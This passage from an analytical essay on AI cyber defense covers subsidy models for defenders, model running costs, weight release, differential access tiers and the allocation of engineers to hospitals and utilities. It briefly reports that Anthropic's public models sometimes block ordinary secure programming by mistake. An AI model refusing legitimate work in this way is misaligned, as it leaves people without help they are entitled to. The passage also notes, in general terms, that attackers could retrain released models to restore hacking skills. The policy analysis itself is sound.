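where p is the chance that the protection works, B the benefit of staying secure, C the cost of the protection and W the loss if it fails. In the main example, strong protection works 82 percent of the time and costs 0.41, while weak protection works 75 percent of the time and costs 0.20. With the values that Bashir and colleagues chose for B and W, strong protection yields 0.165 and weak protection 0.188. Defenders therefore drift toward weak protection. An attack on a weakly protected defender earns 0.30 on average, so the attacks continue. An attack on a strongly protected one would lose 0.51.

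Bashir and colleagues then add committed defenders, such as government agencies or security vendors, who use strong protection whatever it costs them. In a further version, a subsidy covers these defenders' full cost. The results are averages over 10,000 games with randomly chosen values:

| | Use of strong protection | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| No committed defenders | 58% | 13.4% |
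| Six committed, no subsidy | 81% | 10.8% |
| Six committed, with subsidy | 99.8% | 8.8% |
| All 100 committed, no subsidy | 100% | 9.1% |

Commitment alone reduces successful attacks by 19 percent, and a subsidy for the same six defenders raises the reduction to 34 percent. Attack rates varied widely across games, with standard deviations about as large as the averages.

Six subsidies are enough in the main example because Bashir and colleagues assume that other defenders respond to the average payoff from strong protection, including the subsidies. Six payments of 0.41, spread over 100 defenders, raise that average by 0.025, from 0.165 to 0.190, just above the 0.188 for weak protection. Five payments would raise it only to 0.186.

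But a defender that switches for this reason gets no subsidy and pays the 0.41 itself. If it is still under attack, it ends up with 0.165, less than it had before. The result depends on ordinary defenders copying subsidized ones without noticing the subsidy, and a hospital with a tight budget would surely notice. Dividing the same money equally among all 100 defenders would give each 0.025, enough to make strong protection worth its price to all of them.

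With ten committed defenders, the subsidy raises defenders' average welfare from 0.274 to 0.315. That gain of 0.041 equals the cost of the ten subsidies spread over 100 defenders, so it disappears if taxpayers' money is counted. The model gives some reason to expect that subsidies would reduce successful attacks, but no reason to think that paying a few prominent defenders is the best way to spend the money. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the model also assumes attackers are all alike and never adapt.

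Companies have started to subsidize users directly. In September, OpenAI offered $1 billion in credits to cyber defenders, including those who want Daybreak but can't afford it, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. How much protection the credits buy depends on which model they pay for. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and compare relying on it to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions.

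A hospital's security system might read 100 million tokens of activity records a day. This would have cost $2,500 a day at Mythos Preview's original price, and would cost $800 with Mythos 5.2. A model 25 times cheaper than Mythos Preview could do it for $100. If the cheaper model read everything and passed the most suspicious 1 percent to Mythos 5.2, the total would be $108, excluding the cost of the models' answers. The saving is only worthwhile if the cheaper model rarely misses something Mythos would have caught.

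### Releasing the model

If cheap models can do most of the defensive work, developers could publish the weights and let every defender run its own copy. A hospital could then keep its records on its own computers, and no company or government could switch the model off. Claude Security's early results support part of this argument, because its first customers repaired their code quickly with a model weaker than Mythos Preview.

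The software around a model also affects what it can do. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave existing models better supporting tools, and the models then completed complex attacks they had previously failed to carry out. Defenders can build such tools too, but if a model is openly released, attackers can add their own tools to it and run it where nobody monitors them.

A developer can instead keep the weights and offer the model to the public with safeguards. This is safer but helps defenders much less. Anthropic's public models block most security work, and the company admits that they sometimes block ordinary secure programming by mistake.

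A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could first try to make the model safer, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data. But much of a model's hacking skill probably comes from general programming ability, which the developer could hardly remove without ruining the model. Attackers could also try to restore the missing skills with further training, at a small fraction of the original training cost, and defenders who need those skills for testing would have to do the same.

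Withholding a strong model probably keeps its abilities from attackers for only months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the period before attackers gain these abilities a "defender's window" and argues for getting advanced AI to defenders before it closes.

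### Matching access to defenders

Defenders can't all get help at once, so someone has to decide who comes first and how much access each should have. In 2025, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed a method called differential access. *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), by Ee and Kraprayoon, describes the aim as maximizing the gap between defenders' and attackers' capabilities.

The proposal has three approaches, which become stricter as models become more capable. For low-risk capabilities, developers should promote access by publishing a model or helping defenders adopt it. For riskier ones, they should manage access through identity checks and several tiers of access. If a system could, for example, give a small criminal gang the abilities of a state, they should deny access by default and let only a few selected defenders use it. A model's strongest skill determines how strict to be, so a model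 that is mediocre at most tasks but as good as a state's hackers at a single task counts as highly dangerous.

Glasswing was close to denial by default when it began in April, and Anthropic's three tiers are a form of managed access. Mythos became more capable during the six months this change took. Under the proposal, loosening access to a more capable model makes sense only if the safeguards also improved, or if so many others were about to have similar models that restricting this one no longer achieved much.

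The proposal ranks defenders by how much depends on them (criticality) and how well they could use the tools safely (maturity). This gives three groups to help:

| Kind of defender | Criticality | Maturity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Makers of operating systems, cloud providers, large security companies |
| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Many operators of power grids, pipelines and water systems |
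| Force multipliers | Lower | High | Independent security researchers, universities |

The case for giving a powerful model to only a few holders mostly holds for keystone defenders. A repair to an operating system or a browser protects everyone who installs it, and these organizations have the staff to make repairs. OpenAI used GPT-6 to find at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, and CyberScoop reports that the owners have patched them all. But a large security company is also a keystone defender, and it sells most of its protection to subscribers. If it gets a powerful model first, the benefit may go only to its customers.

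Low-maturity critical actors need protection for their own systems, and published patches can provide only part of it. The 2025 proposal reviews five attacks on critical infrastructure, and three of them exploited no major software flaw. In one of these, the Colonial Pipeline attack, the weak point was a remote connection that did not require a second proof of identity. The other two attacks used software flaws, but poor configuration contributed to both. Five selected cases can't show how common such configuration problems are, but correcting a company's settings requires someone to examine that company's network, and fixing a shared library can't replace that work.

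The operators often can't do this themselves, because much of their control equipment is decades old and cut off from outside networks, and few of them employ anyone who knows AI. So the proposal recommends giving advanced tools to the companies that already monitor and test these systems. The operator would receive a private defense without holding the model. This is in effect output-only access, except that a person at the supplier directs the model.

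The researchers the proposal calls "force multipliers" are a harder case. They often produce a public good by finding and reporting flaws in open-source code. But according to the proposal, they would probably be among the first to lose access if a model suddenly became more dangerous, because there are many of them and they are hard to supervise. OpenAI's rule against individual applications for Daybreak Red has a similar effect. The public may lose little while maintainers have more reports than they can handle. The loss would be larger for obscure projects that no keystone defender uses, where an independent researcher might be the only person looking for flaws.

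### What access leaves undone

A year after making the proposal, Ee and Kraprayoon argued that AI companies had adopted only half of it. The companies were managing access, which gives defenders a head start, but they had no concrete strategy for helping the organizations that most needed protection. Ee and Kraprayoon compared this to China's Covid-19 policy. Lockdowns kept the virus out for two years, but too few elderly people got vaccinated in that time, and many died when the restrictions ended.

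One proposal is for governments to lead a program modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines quickly. The program would first choose whom to help. It could start with security and cloud companies, because they have many customers, or with services such as water and electricity, because failures there have serious consequences. It would then turn general models into tools that a hospital or utility can use, and test them on simulated copies of real control systems, where a mistake can't cut off anyone's water. Finally, engineers would install the tools at each organization. A US government program called UPGRADE is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals' systems.

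Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that installing every patch is often unnecessary and would disrupt hospitals and utilities, which have to keep their systems running all day. They recommend AI tools that identify urgent flaws and suggest other protection for machines that can't be shut down for patching. For example, a utility might block outside connections to a vulnerable pump until its next scheduled maintenance.

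On October 8, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing had found many flaws but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." It announced a program that gives the defenders of power grids, water systems and transportation networks access to its models and sends them engineers. The engineers are a rival good, because an engineer helping one defender can't help another at the same time, so it matters where Anthropic sends them.

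Suppose 1,000 hospitals need help and an engineer spends four weeks at each. Twenty engineers would take 200 weeks, nearly four years, to visit them all. But if 800 of the hospitals buy their security from 20 companies, one engineer could work at each company and together they could cover those hospitals in ten weeks. Visiting the other 200 hospitals would take another 40 weeks, for a total of 50, which is close to the longest lead that Anthropic expected to have over its rivals.
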